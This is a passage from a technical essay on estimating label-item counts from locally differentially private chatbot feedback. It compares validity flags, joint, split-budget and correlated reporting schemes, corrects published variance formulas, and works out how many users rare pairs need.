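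In the running example, suppose the developer asks all million users which of the 500 categories they gave a thumbs down, and 500,000 of them gave a thumbs up instead. Random substitution adds 500,000/500 = 1,000 phantom users to every category. The category for advice about a particular medicine has 200 real thumbs down, but the estimate will average 1,200. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the number of phantom users grows in proportion to the number of real ones.

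The bias is the same for every item, so on average it leaves their ranking unchanged. But it distorts the comparison between labels that a reward model would learn from. Suppose another 1,800 users gave the medical advice a thumbs up, so 10% of its ratings are negative. If the developer also asks about thumbs up in the same way, both estimates gain 1,000 extra users on average. They then average 1,200 down and 2,800 up, which makes the advice look 30% negative. The distortion is greatest for rare categories, since 1,000 extra users hardly change a count of 20,000. Mao and colleagues describe their formula for the one-group-per-label design as unbiased, but it omits this term.

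A developer who knows m can subtract m/d from each count. However, the developer can't work out m from the reports, because with random substitution the estimates for all the items add up to n on average, however many responses are invalid. The figure has to come from another source. *Local Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection in Data Streams with Bounded Memory* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) deals with this problem in a method for tracking popular items, where a device sometimes replaces an unpopular item with a random popular one. The correction requires the share of data that belongs to popular items, which is taken from a warm-up round or from prior knowledge. If such a figure is out of date, some bias remains. A developer who believes that m is 450,000 when it is really 500,000 will leave every count 100 too high, an error half the size of the true number for the rare category.

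People can also substitute answers themselves. *BiSample* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2020) considers users who give a fake answer because they think the privacy guarantee is too weak. In one set of simulations, these users all entered the highest possible value, and in another they entered random values. Both kinds of fake answer generally biased the estimated average, although random ones did no harm when the true values were spread evenly. Raising ε reduced the noise but led more users to lie, which could make the estimates worse. The size of this effect depends on an invented distribution of privacy preferences, in which half of users would not answer truthfully at ε = 5.

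A device that always picks the nearest category makes a similar mistake. Responses that fit nowhere will concentrate in the closest categories, so the bias in those categories can be much larger than m/d, and no simple formula removes it. It would be safer for the device to treat a response as invalid when even the nearest category is a poor match.

### Adding a validity flag

Mao and colleagues avoid substitution by adding one bit, a validity flag, to unary encoding. For a valid answer, the device writes the usual d bits with a single 1 and sets the flag to 0. For an invalid answer, it writes d zeros and sets the flag to 1. With 500 items, the device writes 501 bits in total.

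The device then randomises every bit, including the flag, with the OUE probabilities p = 1/2 and q = 1/(e^ε + 1). The server discards any report whose flag arrives as a 1 and counts the items in the remaining reports.

The flag doesn't use any extra privacy budget. It adds one position to each row, but every row still contains exactly one 1, whether or not the answer is valid, so the privacy argument for ordinary unary encoding applies unchanged. The server discards reports only after the devices have randomised them, so discarding them reveals nothing more about anyone.

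Because the flag is noisy, the server throws away some valid reports and keeps some invalid ones. Let N₁ be the number of users who hold the item the developer is counting, N₂ the number who hold another valid item, and m the number with an invalid response. A holder's report survives and supports the item with probability p(1 − q). For other valid users the probability is q(1 − q). An invalid user's flag must turn from 1 to 0, which has probability 1 − p, and the item's bit must turn from 0 to 1, which has probability q. The expected count is therefore

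E[C] = N₁p(1 − q) + N₂q(1 − q) + mq(1 − p)

To correct this count, the developer needs an estimate of m, and the flags supply one. If F reports arrive with the flag at 1, ordinary calibration gives m ≈ (F − nq)/(p − q). Substituting this into the equation and solving for N₁ leads to a simple formula. Let U = n − F be the number of reports that survive. Then

estimate = (C − qU) / [(p − q)(1 − q)]

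The formula works because a surviving report from a user who doesn't hold the item supports it with probability q, whether or not that user's answer was valid. Subtracting qU therefore cancels these users' support on average. Each user who holds the item adds an average of (p − q)(1 − q) to the remainder, so dividing by that amount recovers N₁.

For the thumbs-down question at ε = 1, the server should expect to keep about 615,529 of the million reports and discard the rest. About 165,575 of those kept should support the medical advice category. If nobody had given that category a thumbs down, the expected number would be 0.2689 × 615,529, or about 165,541. The difference is 34 reports, and dividing by 0.169 gives the correct count of 200. This removes the phantoms from the estimate, but chance typically moves the difference by about 348 reports, ten times the expected difference.

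### Keeping every report

The developer could use the same encoding without discarding anything. "Invalid" then becomes the 501st answer on the list, so every user holds exactly one answer. The ordinary estimate, (C − nq)/(p − q), is unbiased for every item, and the developer doesn't need to know m.

The flag is still useful for estimating how many responses were invalid. With a million users, half of them invalid, and ε = 1, that estimate has a standard deviation of about 2,045 users, or 0.2 percentage points. Without the flag, a device could send 500 randomised zeros for an invalid answer and still satisfy ε-LDP. The developer would then have to subtract the sum of the 500 item estimates from n, which gives a standard deviation of about 43,000 users.

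*PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019) also treats a missing answer as an answer. Users have rated different numbers of items, so the device of a user with too few adds dummy items up to a fixed number, then picks one entry at random to report. The dummies have their own places on the list, so they don't inflate the count of any real item.

Sun and colleagues let unwilling users enter a null value in place of a fake answer. For thumbs, their method would work like this. Each device chooses at random between the questions "Did you give a thumbs up?" and "Did you give a thumbs down?" It sends a randomised yes or no, along with which question it chose. The true answer to either question is "no" for someone who gave no rating. If u and v are the shares of "yes" reports to the two questions, and p is now the chance that a yes/no report is true, then

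estimated share with no rating = (1 − u − v) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 30% of users gave a thumbs up, 10% gave a thumbs down and 60% gave neither. At ε = 1, about 40.8% of reports to the first question and 31.5% of reports to the second will be "yes". The formula then estimates the share who gave neither as 0.277/0.462 = 60%. This removes the bias from fake answers, but the developer still doesn't know what users who gave no rating thought of the response. If unhappy users are less willing to answer, the average among those who answer will be too favourable.

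With GRR, an "other" category can also reduce noise by making the list much shorter. One method that Li and colleagues propose keeps a short list of popular items and merges the rest into one symbol. At ε = 1, GRR's variance per user is about 14,000 for a list of 41,270 items, the size of one domain in their experiments, and about 7.4 for a list of 20 items plus "other". The drawback is that the server can't tell which unlisted item a user has when the report is "other". When the least popular item on the short list is about to lose its place, the devices must return to reporting from the full list so that the server can find a replacement. A chatbot developer would have a similar problem, because a large "other" count shows that the categories need revising but not which ones to add.

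Local hashing doesn't need a special category for answers that aren't on the list. A device can hash such an answer, and its report will support any listed item with probability 1/g, as for any other user who doesn't hold that item. The original 2017 version of the pruning method works this way. Mao and colleagues attribute random substitution to a later version.

### Does discarding reports reduce the noise?

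Mao and colleagues prove that the count of surviving reports always has a lower variance than an OUE count with random substitution, and conclude that their method is better. But they compare raw counts, before calibration. Discarding reports also shrinks the signal, because each holder now adds (p − q)(1 − q) to the count on average, instead of p − q. At ε = 1, the variance of the raw count from each valid user who doesn't hold the item falls by about 20%, but the square of the signal falls by 47%. Mao and colleagues point out that the signal shrinks equally for all items, which preserves their order on average. Whether a particular ranking is correct still depends on the size of the gaps between the items' counts relative to the noise.

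A fairer test compares the variances of the calibrated estimates. For a rare item, the variance per user is:

- q(1 − q)/(p − q)² for every user, if the developer keeps all reports;
- q/(p − q)² for a valid user, if the developer discards flagged reports;
- q(1 − p)/[(p − q)²(1 − q)] for an invalid user, if the developer discards flagged reports.

With the OUE probabilities, these formulas give the following results.

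| ε | Keep all: any user | Discard: valid user | Discard: invalid user | Discarding is better if the invalid share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 20.2 | never better |
| 1 | 3.68 | 5.04 | 3.45 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.822 | 0.467 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.0760 | 0.0774 | 0.0394 | 4% |

The last column is q(1 − q)/(p − q). It exceeds 100% below ε ≈ 0.88, so discarding always adds noise there. This happens because the server discards half of the invalid reports at any ε, but it also loses a share q of the valid ones, which falls from 27% at ε = 1 to 1.8% at ε = 4.

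For the thumbs-down question, where half the responses are invalid, discarding them raises the standard deviation from 1,919 users to 2,059 at ε = 1, but lowers it from 276 to 242 at ε = 4. At ε = 1, discarding could reduce the variance by at most about 6%, and only if nearly all responses were invalid, as they might be if every device had to report even when its user had rated nothing.

These figures assume that the developer uses the number of surviving reports, U, in the correction. A developer who knows m from another source might instead subtract a fixed amount based on it. At ε = 1, this would raise the variances to about 5.5 per valid user and 4.1 per invalid user, because a fixed correction doesn't adjust when more reports than usual survive by chance. The count C tends to rise with the number of surviving reports, and subtracting qU cancels much of that rise.

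### The flag in an experiment

Mao and colleagues tested the flag on anime viewing data, looking for the 20 most-watched titles for each gender at ε = 5 with a method that prunes the list in rounds. The F1 score here is the fraction of the true top 20 that the method found. When devices reported the label and item as one pair, replacing random substitution with the flag raised the score from 0.261 to 0.280, or from about 5.2 correct titles to 5.6. When devices reported them separately, with half the budget for each, the score rose from 0.159 to 0.214, or from about 3.2 titles to 4.3. Shuffling the candidates between rounds, another of their changes, helped more in both cases, with scores of 0.316 and 0.241.

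The calculation above also favours discarding in these conditions. At ε = 5, discarding reduces noise if more than about 1% of responses are invalid. With separate reporting, the item gets a budget of only 2.5, and the threshold rises to about 17%. Mao and colleagues say that most of the data is invalid by the later rounds.

But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from discarding reports, because Mao and colleagues did not test the flag with every report kept. Random substitution adds some noise, since chance decides which items receive the phantoms, so part of the gain may come from ending the substitution.

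Besides keeping or discarding flagged reports, a developer can give them a reduced weight and still get an unbiased estimate. If A is the share of reports that are unflagged and B is the share that are flagged, the variance for a rare item is lowest when each unflagged report has a weight of 1 and each flagged report has a weight of qA/[(1 − q)B]. For the thumbs-down question at ε = 1, the flagged weight is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 1,867 users, slightly lower than the 1,919 from keeping everything. At ε = 4, the flagged weight falls to 0.05, which is almost the same as discarding those reports.

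## How can a label and its item be reported together?

Training a reward model requires knowing which label goes with which item. If a developer knows only that 2,000 users rated advice about a medicine and that 500,000 users gave a thumbs down to something, the developer can't tell how many people disliked the advice. The device therefore has to preserve the link between the label and the item when it reports them.

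Randomising the label on its own damages the link between the label and its item. Suppose a user gave a thumbs up for help with an email, and the device changes it to a thumbs down. If the device then reports the item as usual, the server may count a complaint about email help from someone who liked it. With a privacy budget of 0.5 for the label, devices change 37.8% of labels. The 20,000 users who liked email help would then add as many thumbs down to the uncorrected count for email help as 12,100 real complaints would.

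Mao and colleagues compare four schemes for reporting label-item pairs. Here n is the number of users, n_L is the number whose label is L, and h is the number who hold the pair the developer is counting. There are c labels and d items. For the rare pair in the running example, a thumbs down for the medical advice, n = 1,000,000, n_L = 500,000, h = 200, c = 2 and d = 500.

### Asking each user about one label

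One scheme, described in the previous section, randomly divides the users into one group per label. Each device can use all of ε on the item because the server already knows which label the device was asked about. The server multiplies each group's result by c to estimate the total for all users.

In the version that Mao and colleagues test, a user with a different label substitutes a random item, and their formula does not correct the resulting bias. As before, the remedy is to treat "invalid" as a 501st answer.

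With that change, the estimate is right on average, and its standard deviation is about 2,714 users at ε = 1. This is √2 times OUE's usual 1,919, because only half of the users answer the question about thumbs down. With c labels, the factor is √c.

### Putting every pair on one list

The joint scheme, which the running example has used until now, treats each of the c × d combinations of a label and an item as a single answer. This keeps each label with its item and makes every possible answer valid. The standard deviation of OUE's estimate for any rare pair is 1,919 users.

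*Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (2020), a survey, states that the variance of this approach is proportional to the size of the list. That is true of GRR, but OUE's error for a single pair doesn't depend on the length of the list. OUE's error does grow when the developer adds up estimates for many pairs. If the developer sums the estimates for all 500 thumbs-down pairs to find out how many users gave a thumbs down, the total has a standard deviation of about 42,900.

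### Splitting the budget

A device can also randomise the label with a budget of ε₁ and the item with a budget of ε₂, where ε₁ + ε₂ = ε. Mao and colleagues use GRR for the label and OUE for the item. Let p₁ and q₁ be the probabilities for the label, and p₂ and q₂ those for the item.

To correct for items that arrive under the wrong label, the server can calibrate the two parts of each report and multiply them. Let a be 1 if the report's label is L and 0 otherwise, and let b be the item's bit. The estimate is the sum over all reports of

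(a − q₁)/(p₁ − q₁) × (b − q₂)/(p₂ − q₂)

The left-hand factor averages 1 for a user with label L and 0 for anyone else. The right-hand factor does the same for the item. Since the device randomises the label and the item independently, the product of the two factors averages 1 for users who have both and 0 for everyone else. Mao and colleagues give a longer formula for the estimate, which simplifies to this one.

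The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. Halving the item's budget from 1 to 0.5 raises OUE's variance from 3.7 to 15.7 per user, and the noise in the label multiplies this further. For the rare pair, the standard deviation is about 8,320 users, more than four times that of the joint scheme. The survey describes a more elaborate way to recover pairs from separate reports. It starts by assuming that all combinations are equally common, then repeatedly updates that guess to fit the reports. The survey notes that dividing the budget gives this method a large variance too.

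Much of the research on reporting several facts about a user avoids splitting the budget but does not preserve the link between the facts. Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols*, prove that it is better for each device to report one randomly chosen fact with the full budget. For two facts at ε = 1, OUE's variance is 7.4 per user with this approach and 15.7 with a split budget. But the method is designed to count each fact separately, so a developer who used it could estimate that 2,000 users rated the medical advice without learning whether 200 or 1,800 of them disliked it.

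In *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy*, Seeam, Zheng and Hu (2025) have each device send a complete record. The device randomises one attribute with the full privacy budget and makes up the others, using relationships that the server estimated from an earlier group of users. This can improve the separate counts for each attribute, but it would be a poor source of label-item pairs because half of every pair would be made up from the earlier estimate.

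### Letting the new label decide what happens to the item

Mao and colleagues' fourth scheme, correlated perturbation, also splits the budget, but the device randomises the label first. If the label changes, the device marks the item as invalid using the validity flag described in the previous section.

If a user gives a thumbs up for help with an email and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.5, the device sends the label "up" with probability 0.622 and "down" with probability 0.378.

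If the label is still "up", the device writes a row of 501 bits with a 1 for email help and a 0 everywhere else, including the flag. It then randomises the row with OUE. The 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/2, and each 0 turns into a 1 with probability 0.378.

If the label has changed to "down", the device writes 500 zeros for the items and sets the flag to 1. It randomises this row in the same way, so the flag stays 1 with probability 0.5 and each item's bit becomes 1 with probability 0.378.

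The server discards the report if the flag arrives as a 1. Otherwise, it adds the report to the counts for the label it received. The report therefore counts towards "thumbs up for email help" with probability 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.5 = 0.194. It counts towards "thumbs down for email help" with probability 0.378 × 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.071, the same as for a thumbs down on any other item. A changed label therefore adds the same amount of noise to every item, instead of turning a compliment about email help into a complaint about it.

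### Why the total cost is ε₁ + ε₂

The second step depends on whether the label changed, which might seem to reveal something extra. To see that it doesn't, take any report, consisting of a label L′ and a row of bits R, and any two users. The probability that a user sends the report is

P(L′ | true label) × P(R | L′, true pair)

Since the device uses GRR with budget ε₁, the left-hand probability for one user is at most e^(ε₁) times that for the other. For the right-hand probability, L′ is fixed. Before randomisation, each user's row has exactly one 1, either at the item or at the flag, so the earlier proof for unary encoding applies and the ratio is at most e^(ε₂). Multiplying the two bounds gives e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the scheme satisfies ε-LDP.

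Some reports reach this limit exactly. For example, one user might give the medical advice a thumbs down while another gives email help a thumbs up. Consider the report with the label "down", a 1 for medical advice and a 0 for the flag. The first user is e^(ε₁) times as likely as the second to send that label and e^(ε₂) times as likely to send that row, so the developer can't claim a total below ε₁ + ε₂.

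### Deriving the estimate

Three kinds of user can add to C, the number of unflagged reports that arrive with label L and a 1 for the item:

- A user who holds the pair adds to it with probability p₁(1 − q₂)p₂. The label must survive, the flag must stay at 0 and the item's 1 must survive.
- A user with label L and a different item adds to it with probability p₁(1 − q₂)q₂, because the item's bit must turn from 0 to 1.
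- A user with a different label adds to it with probability q₁(1 − p₂)q₂. The label must change to L, the flag must turn from 1 to 0 and the item's bit must turn from 0 to 1.

The expected count is therefore

E[C] = h·p₁(1 − q₂)p₂ + (n_L − h)·p₁(1 − q₂)q₂ + (n − n_L)·q₁(1 − p₂)q₂

The server doesn't know n_L but can estimate it from T, the number of reports that arrive with label L, flagged or not. Ordinary calibration gives n̂_L = (T − nq₁)/(p₁ − q₁). Solving the equation for h gives

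estimate = [C − n̂_L·p₁(1 − q₂)q₂ − (n − n̂_L)·q₁(1 − p₂)q₂] / [p₁(1 − q₂)(p₂ − q₂)]

This is Mao and colleagues' estimate with the terms rearranged, and it is unbiased. For the rare pair, the expected value of C is about 108,784, compared with 108,774 if nobody held the pair. The 200 real complaints add fewer than 10 reports to that expected value, while chance typically moves C by about 309.

### The missing covariance

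The estimate uses two counts, C and T, which both vary by chance. In the running example, the part based on C has a variance of 42.4 million and the part based on T has one of 9.8 million. Mao and colleagues' variance formula adds these, for a total variance of 52.2 million and a standard deviation of about 7,230 users.

Adding the variances would be correct if the two counts were independent. But they come from the same reports, and a report can only add to C if it also adds to T. When an unusually large number of labels change to "down" by chance, both counts tend to rise. Since the estimate subtracts a multiple of T, some of the error cancels out. The covariance, which measures how far the counts move together, is

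Cov(C, T) = [h·p₁(1 − q₂)p₂ + (n_L − h)·p₁(1 − q₂)q₂](1 − p₁) + (n − n_L)·q₁(1 − p₂)q₂(1 − q₁)

This is about 49,800 here. After rescaling, it reduces the variance by 13.5 million to 38.7 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 6,220. The published formula therefore overstates the typical error by about 16%.

Mao and colleagues also ran simulations with four labels and four items, repeating each 1,000 times at ε = 1. The variance rose with the number of users who had the label and barely changed with the number who had the pair. Both patterns occur with or without the covariance, so they couldn't have revealed the omission.

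The omission matters more when comparing schemes. The paper's theorem that correlated perturbation always has a lower variance than separate reporting relies on the incomplete formula. With the covariance included, correlated perturbation is clearly better at ε = 1, where it requires 6,220 users and separate reporting requires 8,320. At ε = 4, it is slightly worse, requiring 717 users compared with 702.

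### Should any budget go to the label?

A different estimate gets more out of the same reports. Let B be the number of reports with label L and a 1 for the item, whatever their flags. Then

estimate = (B − q₂T) / [p₁(p₂ − q₂)]

This is unbiased because every user who doesn't hold the pair, but whose report arrives with label L, has a 0 in the item's position before randomisation, either because they have a different item or because the device marked their item as invalid. That 0 becomes a 1 with probability q₂, so subtracting q₂T cancels the contribution of these reports on average. The standard deviation falls from 6,220 users to about 4,500. The estimate no longer uses the flag, which is consistent with the earlier finding that discarding flagged reports always adds noise when the item's budget is below about 0.88.

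The equal split is also a poor choice for counting in the running example. With Mao and colleagues' estimate, spending 0.2 on the label and 0.8 on the item would cut the standard deviation to about 4,330. With the estimate that keeps every report, it is best for the device to pick a label at random and spend the whole budget on the item. This amounts to dividing the users by label and gives a standard deviation of 2,714. With two labels, a random label is right half the time, and spending half the budget on the label raises that to only 62% while making the item much noisier.

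Mao and colleagues tested different splits and found that the best share for the label was between 0.4 and 0.6, though the choice made little difference. However, they used synthetic data with 5, 10 or 20 labels and scored each split by how well it found the most popular items, which is a different task from counting pairs. The label's budget is also more useful when there are more labels. With ten equally common labels and ε = 4, an equal split has a standard deviation of about 600 if the server keeps every report, compared with 870 for dividing the users by label. The joint scheme's standard deviation is still much lower, at 276.

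### Randomising the item first

Gu and colleagues also make one part of the report depend on the other, but in the opposite order. Their method estimates, for example, how many people watched a film and what they thought of it. For thumbs, the device would send one symbol for each item, using 0 for "not rated", 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. It marks the user's own item as rated half the time and, when it does, attaches the true label with a fixed probability. It also marks some of the other items as rated and chooses each of their labels with a fair coin toss.

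The coin tosses save privacy budget. When a report contains an item that the user never rated, its label reveals nothing about the user's real label. Gu and colleagues prove that the total cost is

ε = max{ε_label, ε_item + ln[2/(1 + e^(−ε_label))]}

which is less than ε_item + ε_label whenever both are above zero. For a total of 1, the developer can set ε_label = 1 and ε_item = 0.62, although these add up to 1.62.

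The method estimates how many users rated an item and the balance between thumbs up and thumbs down. Together, these estimates give the number of users who hold each item-label pair. In the running example, the standard deviation for a rare pair would be about 2,040 users, only 6% more than with the joint scheme. Making one part of a report depend on the other therefore need not add much error, but the amount depends heavily on the order.

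### Results on medical data

Mao and colleagues compared their four schemes on two public health datasets. The first has records of 100,000 people for diabetes research, with eight features that take up to about 600 values each. The second has 253,680 responses to a US health survey, with 21 features that take at most 84 values each, and is mainly used for predicting heart disease. The researchers divided the users into groups, one for each feature, and estimated how many people had each combination of a label and a feature value. They measured the root mean square error over all these combinations and averaged the results of 20 trials.

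Dividing the users by label did much worse than the joint and separate schemes. Correlated perturbation was noticeably better than separate reporting, especially when ε was small. The joint scheme had the lowest error on the diabetes data. The last two results match the calculations above.

The first does not, since dividing by label should beat both ways of splitting the budget when there are two labels. The likely reason is the bias from random substitution. In the heart disease data, each feature gets about 12,080 users. For a feature with two values and evenly split labels, random substitution would add about 3,020 phantom users to each pair, while the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of only about 150. Uneven labels would make the bias larger for the rarer label. The experiment therefore shows that random substitution is harmful, but not that dividing users by label is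 a bad idea.

Neither dataset contains feedback on a language model. Diagnoses and test results have short lists of values, many of them common, whereas a developer may have hundreds of response categories that few people have rated. The size of the errors relative to the true counts will therefore not carry over to language model feedback, but the comparison of noise levels should, because it depends mainly on ε, the number of labels and how common each label is.

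### Message length

Mao and colleagues object to the joint scheme mainly because its messages are long. With unary encoding, the other schemes send about d bits and the joint scheme sends c × d. In the running example, the other schemes send about 500 bits and the joint scheme sends 1,000, a difference of some 60 bytes per user. With 20 labels and 20,000 items, the joint scheme would send 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, which is a more serious burden.

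The joint scheme can also use local hashing, which gives nearly the same accuracy as unary encoding with a short message. *Private Frequency Estimation via Projective Geometry* (Feldman, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) shortens the message further. Its method gives each answer its own set of possible reports, and the device is more likely to send a report from the true answer's set. A geometric construction makes any two sets overlap by the same amount, so ordinary calibration works. The construction works only for certain numbers of answers, so the developer would pad the 1,000 pairs with unused answers to reach 1,365. The message would then be 11 bits long, and the standard deviation would be about 1,922 users, almost the same as OUE's.

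The server can also process these reports much faster than those of earlier methods with similar accuracy. Feldman and colleagues point out that more computing power or bandwidth can make up for inefficiency but not for inaccuracy. That is a good reason to prefer the joint scheme even when its list is long.

### Choosing a scheme

The table gives the standard deviation, in users, for the rare pair. Schemes that divide the budget between label and item split it equally.

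| Scheme | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Message with unary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1,919 | 276 | 1,000 bits |
| Item first, label attached (budgets set as above) | 2,039 | 276 | 500 three-way symbols |
| Divided by label, "invalid" as an answer | 2,714 | 390 | 501 bits |
| Correlated, every report kept | 4,497 | 683 | 502 bits |
| Correlated, published estimate | 6,220 | 717 | 502 bits |
| Separate | 8,320 | 702 | 501 bits |

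The joint scheme is the best default for counting pairs, with a compact encoding if the list is long. Gu and colleagues' method is nearly as accurate for two opposite labels, and suits a developer who mainly wants to know how many people rated each item and how favourable they were on balance. Dividing the users by label is reasonable when there are only two or three labels and the developer wants a simple question on each device, provided that the list has an entry for invalid answers.

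Splitting the budget makes more sense when the developer also needs the totals for each label. At ε = 1, the label half of a separate or correlated report gives the total number of thumbs down with a standard deviation of about 1,980 users, compared with 42,900 from adding up the joint estimates. Separate reports can also help find each label's most popular items, since the server can use candidates from other labels for those with few users. If the developer splits the budget, correlated perturbation is the better choice at low ε, and the server should keep the flagged reports.

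## Why are rare pairs unreliable, and how many reports are enough?

The joint scheme is the most accurate way to count label-item pairs, but its estimates still have a standard deviation of about 1,919 users in the running example. That is about 10% of the common pair's 20,000 holders, but almost ten times the rare pair's 200. The developer can be fairly sure that the rare pair has fewer than about 4,000 holders, but can't tell whether it has 200 or none.

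### Where the noise comes from

When the item is secret, every user adds noise to the count of every pair. With OUE at ε = 1, each user who holds a pair adds 4.68 to the variance of that pair's count, and each other user adds 3.68.

The 200 holders of the rare pair therefore add about 940 to the variance. If theirs were the only reports, the standard deviation would be 31 users. The other 999,800 users add 3.68 million to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 1,919 users.

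Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of users, n. At ε = 1 it is about √(3.68n), and the number of people who hold the pair hardly affects it. More users therefore help only if some of them hold the pair. If the chatbot gains another million users and none of them dislikes the medical advice, the standard deviation rises from 1,919 to 2,714, while the true count is still 200.

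A better encoding would not remove the square root. *Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) cites a proof by Raef Bassily and Adam Smith that any local method for finding popular answers has a worst-case error at least proportional to √(n log d)/ε, where d is the number of possible answers. The log d appears because the largest of many errors tends to be bigger than the largest of a few.

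Google ran into this limit with RAPPOR, its system for collecting Chrome settings. *Prochlo* (Bittau et al., 2017) reports that an analysis of a billion reports may miss a signal that up to a million of them share, and that RAPPOR-style noise is about ten times the theoretical best case. OUE at ε = 1 would do better, with a standard deviation of about 61,000 for a billion reports, but it could still miss an answer that 100,000 people gave. *Prochlo*, written after three years of running RAPPOR, says that developers had failed to get useful signals from it "in a substantial fraction of cases", partly because of the noise.

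### How many users a pair needs

Let φ be the share of users who hold a pair. The true count is nφ, so the relative error at ε = 1 is

√(3.68n) / (nφ) = 1.92 / (φ√n)

Setting this to 10% and solving for n gives

n ≈ 368/φ²

Because φ is squared, a pair that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many users. The 368 is 100 times OUE's variance per user, and it falls to 72 at ε = 2 and 7.6 at ε = 4. The table shows how many users the developer would need for a relative error of 10%. Its figures include the small second term of the variance, which visibly changes only the figure for the common pair at ε = 4.

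| Share of users who hold the pair | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the common pair) | 926,000 | 186,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.1% (an average pair) | 368 million | 73 million | 7.7 million |
| 0.02% (the rare pair) | 9.2 billion | 1.8 billion | 190 million |

At ε = 1, the developer would need more users than there are people on Earth to measure the rare pair this well. At ε = 4, the largest chatbots might have enough users, but the privacy guarantee would be much weaker.

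Detecting that an answer exists takes fewer reports than measuring its frequency within 10%. *RAPPOR* (2014), the paper that introduced Google's system, gives sample sizes for detection at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Detecting an answer that 1% of people give takes a million reports, one that 0.1% give takes 100 million, and one that 0.01% give takes 10 billion. With the paper's settings, the estimated count from n reports has a standard deviation of 2√n, so the true count in each case is five standard deviations, a relative error of 20%.

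The paper also gives a rule of thumb that n reports can reveal at most about √n/10 different answers. A million users could therefore reveal about 100 of the 1,000 pairs in the running example. This is optimistic because the rule assumes that all answers are equally common. If a few are very popular, fewer people hold the others, which makes them harder to detect.

Small developers are at a disadvantage for the same reason. With 10,000 users at ε = 1, the standard deviation is 192, almost as large as the number of users who hold the common pair (200). *Fair and Differentially Private Distributed Frequency Estimation* (Yang, Tjuawinata and colleagues, 2021) argues that local privacy's need for a large user base gives big companies an unfair advantage.

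### When only the judgement is secret

Label differential privacy requires far fewer reports, because the developer knows which users rated the medical advice and can ignore everyone else's reports. In the running example, 2,000 users rated it. Each sends a randomised yes/no answer with a variance of 0.92, so the standard deviation of the estimated number of thumbs down is 43 users instead of 1,919.

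That is still 21% of the true 200. For a relative error of 10%, the developer would need about 9,200 ratings of the advice. If 0.2% of users rate it, as in the example, that would take 4.6 million users. If the item is secret too, the same accuracy takes 2,000 times as many users.

Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B, and a developer training a reward model wants to distinguish this from an even split. As in the earlier yes/no survey, the expected share of reports for A at ε = 1 is 0.546, only 0.046 above one half. With m votes, the standard deviation of this share is about 0.498/√m, including the sampling error from polling only some users. The developer needs about 464 votes for the gap to equal two standard deviations. This number falls to 168 at ε = 2 and 104 at ε = 4. Without randomisation, the gap would be 0.1 and 96 votes would be enough.

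These numbers don't depend on how many other users the chatbot has, unless the item is secret. In a category with v ratings, 60% of them thumbs up, the true gap between thumbs up and thumbs down is 0.2v. The estimated gap combines the noise of two counts, and with a million users its standard deviation is 2,714 users. For the true gap to equal two standard deviations, v must be about 27,000. With a hundred million users, v must be about 270,000.

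Bittau and colleagues describe a similar contrast in software monitoring. Suppose Google wants to know which of 1,000 apps use which of 100 system functions. They estimate that getting a clear signal for every combination would take a trillion reports. If the server knows which function each report is about, it can analyse the functions separately with 100 million reports each, or 10 billion in total, a hundredth as many. But they warn that this sorting may greatly weaken privacy, because the server then knows for certain that a function was used. A developer who reveals items to get better label counts also gives up some privacy for accuracy.

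### The significance threshold

If the developer checks a single pair, an estimate more than two standard deviations above zero would be reasonable evidence that someone holds it. But if the developer checks a list of 1,000 pairs that nobody holds, about 23 of the estimates would still exceed that threshold by chance.

The RAPPOR paper deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm, α, by the number of answers being tested. Wang and colleagues express the rule as a significance threshold:

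T = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/d) · √Var

Here Var is the variance for an answer that nobody holds, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With α = 0.05 and d = 1,000, each pair has a false-alarm risk of 0.00005, or 3.89 standard deviations. In the running example, this puts the threshold at about 7,470 users. If all 1,000 pairs were empty, the chance that any would pass would be at most about 5%.

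The average pair has 1,000 holders, so it would pass about once in 2,700 surveys. The rare pair would pass about once in 13,000. A pair with exactly 7,470 holders would pass only half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A pair needs about 11,300 holders to pass 98% of the time. A million users can fill at most 88 pairs of that size, which is close to the 100 answers that the rule of thumb allows.

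A larger privacy budget lowers the threshold to about 3,310 users at ε = 2 and 1,070 at ε = 4. Even at ε = 4, the average pair has too few users to reach it. A longer list of pairs barely raises the threshold, which would be about 7,780 users at ε = 1 with 2,000 pairs. Splitting categories more finely hurts mainly because fewer users then hold each pair.

If a pair's estimate is below the threshold, the developer can't tell whether that answer is uncommon or absent, as Wang and colleagues point out. The RAPPOR paper mentions a less strict alternative, which limits the share of accepted answers that are false instead of the chance of accepting any false answer.

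The threshold can also let through more false answers than expected. In one of the paper's simulations, with a million reports, 47 strings passed, and two of them were not in the data, compared with the 0.05 expected from the formula. The excess probably arises because full RAPPOR makes strings share bit positions and uses the same reports both to choose which strings to test and to test them.

### Negative and lucky estimates

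Calibrated estimates are often negative when a pair has few holders. The estimate will be negative in about 46% of surveys for the rare pair and about 30% for an average pair.

Negative estimates are needed to offset the ones that are too high, even though a real count can't be below zero. If the developer replaced every negative estimate for the rare pair with zero, the average estimate over many surveys would rise from 200 to about 870. The next section describes better ways to adjust the counts.

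Negative estimated counts are also a problem for reward models. In the running example, 1,800 users gave the medical advice a thumbs up and 200 gave it a thumbs down. A developer might want to use the logarithm of the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down as a score, by analogy with the Bradley-Terry gap. In about 55% of surveys, at least one of the two estimated counts would be zero or less, so the score could not be calculated.

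Overestimates may do more damage, because they look like discoveries. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pairs are rare, of which 890 have 200 holders each and 10 have 2,000 each. The developer ranks the 900 estimates and investigates the ten largest.

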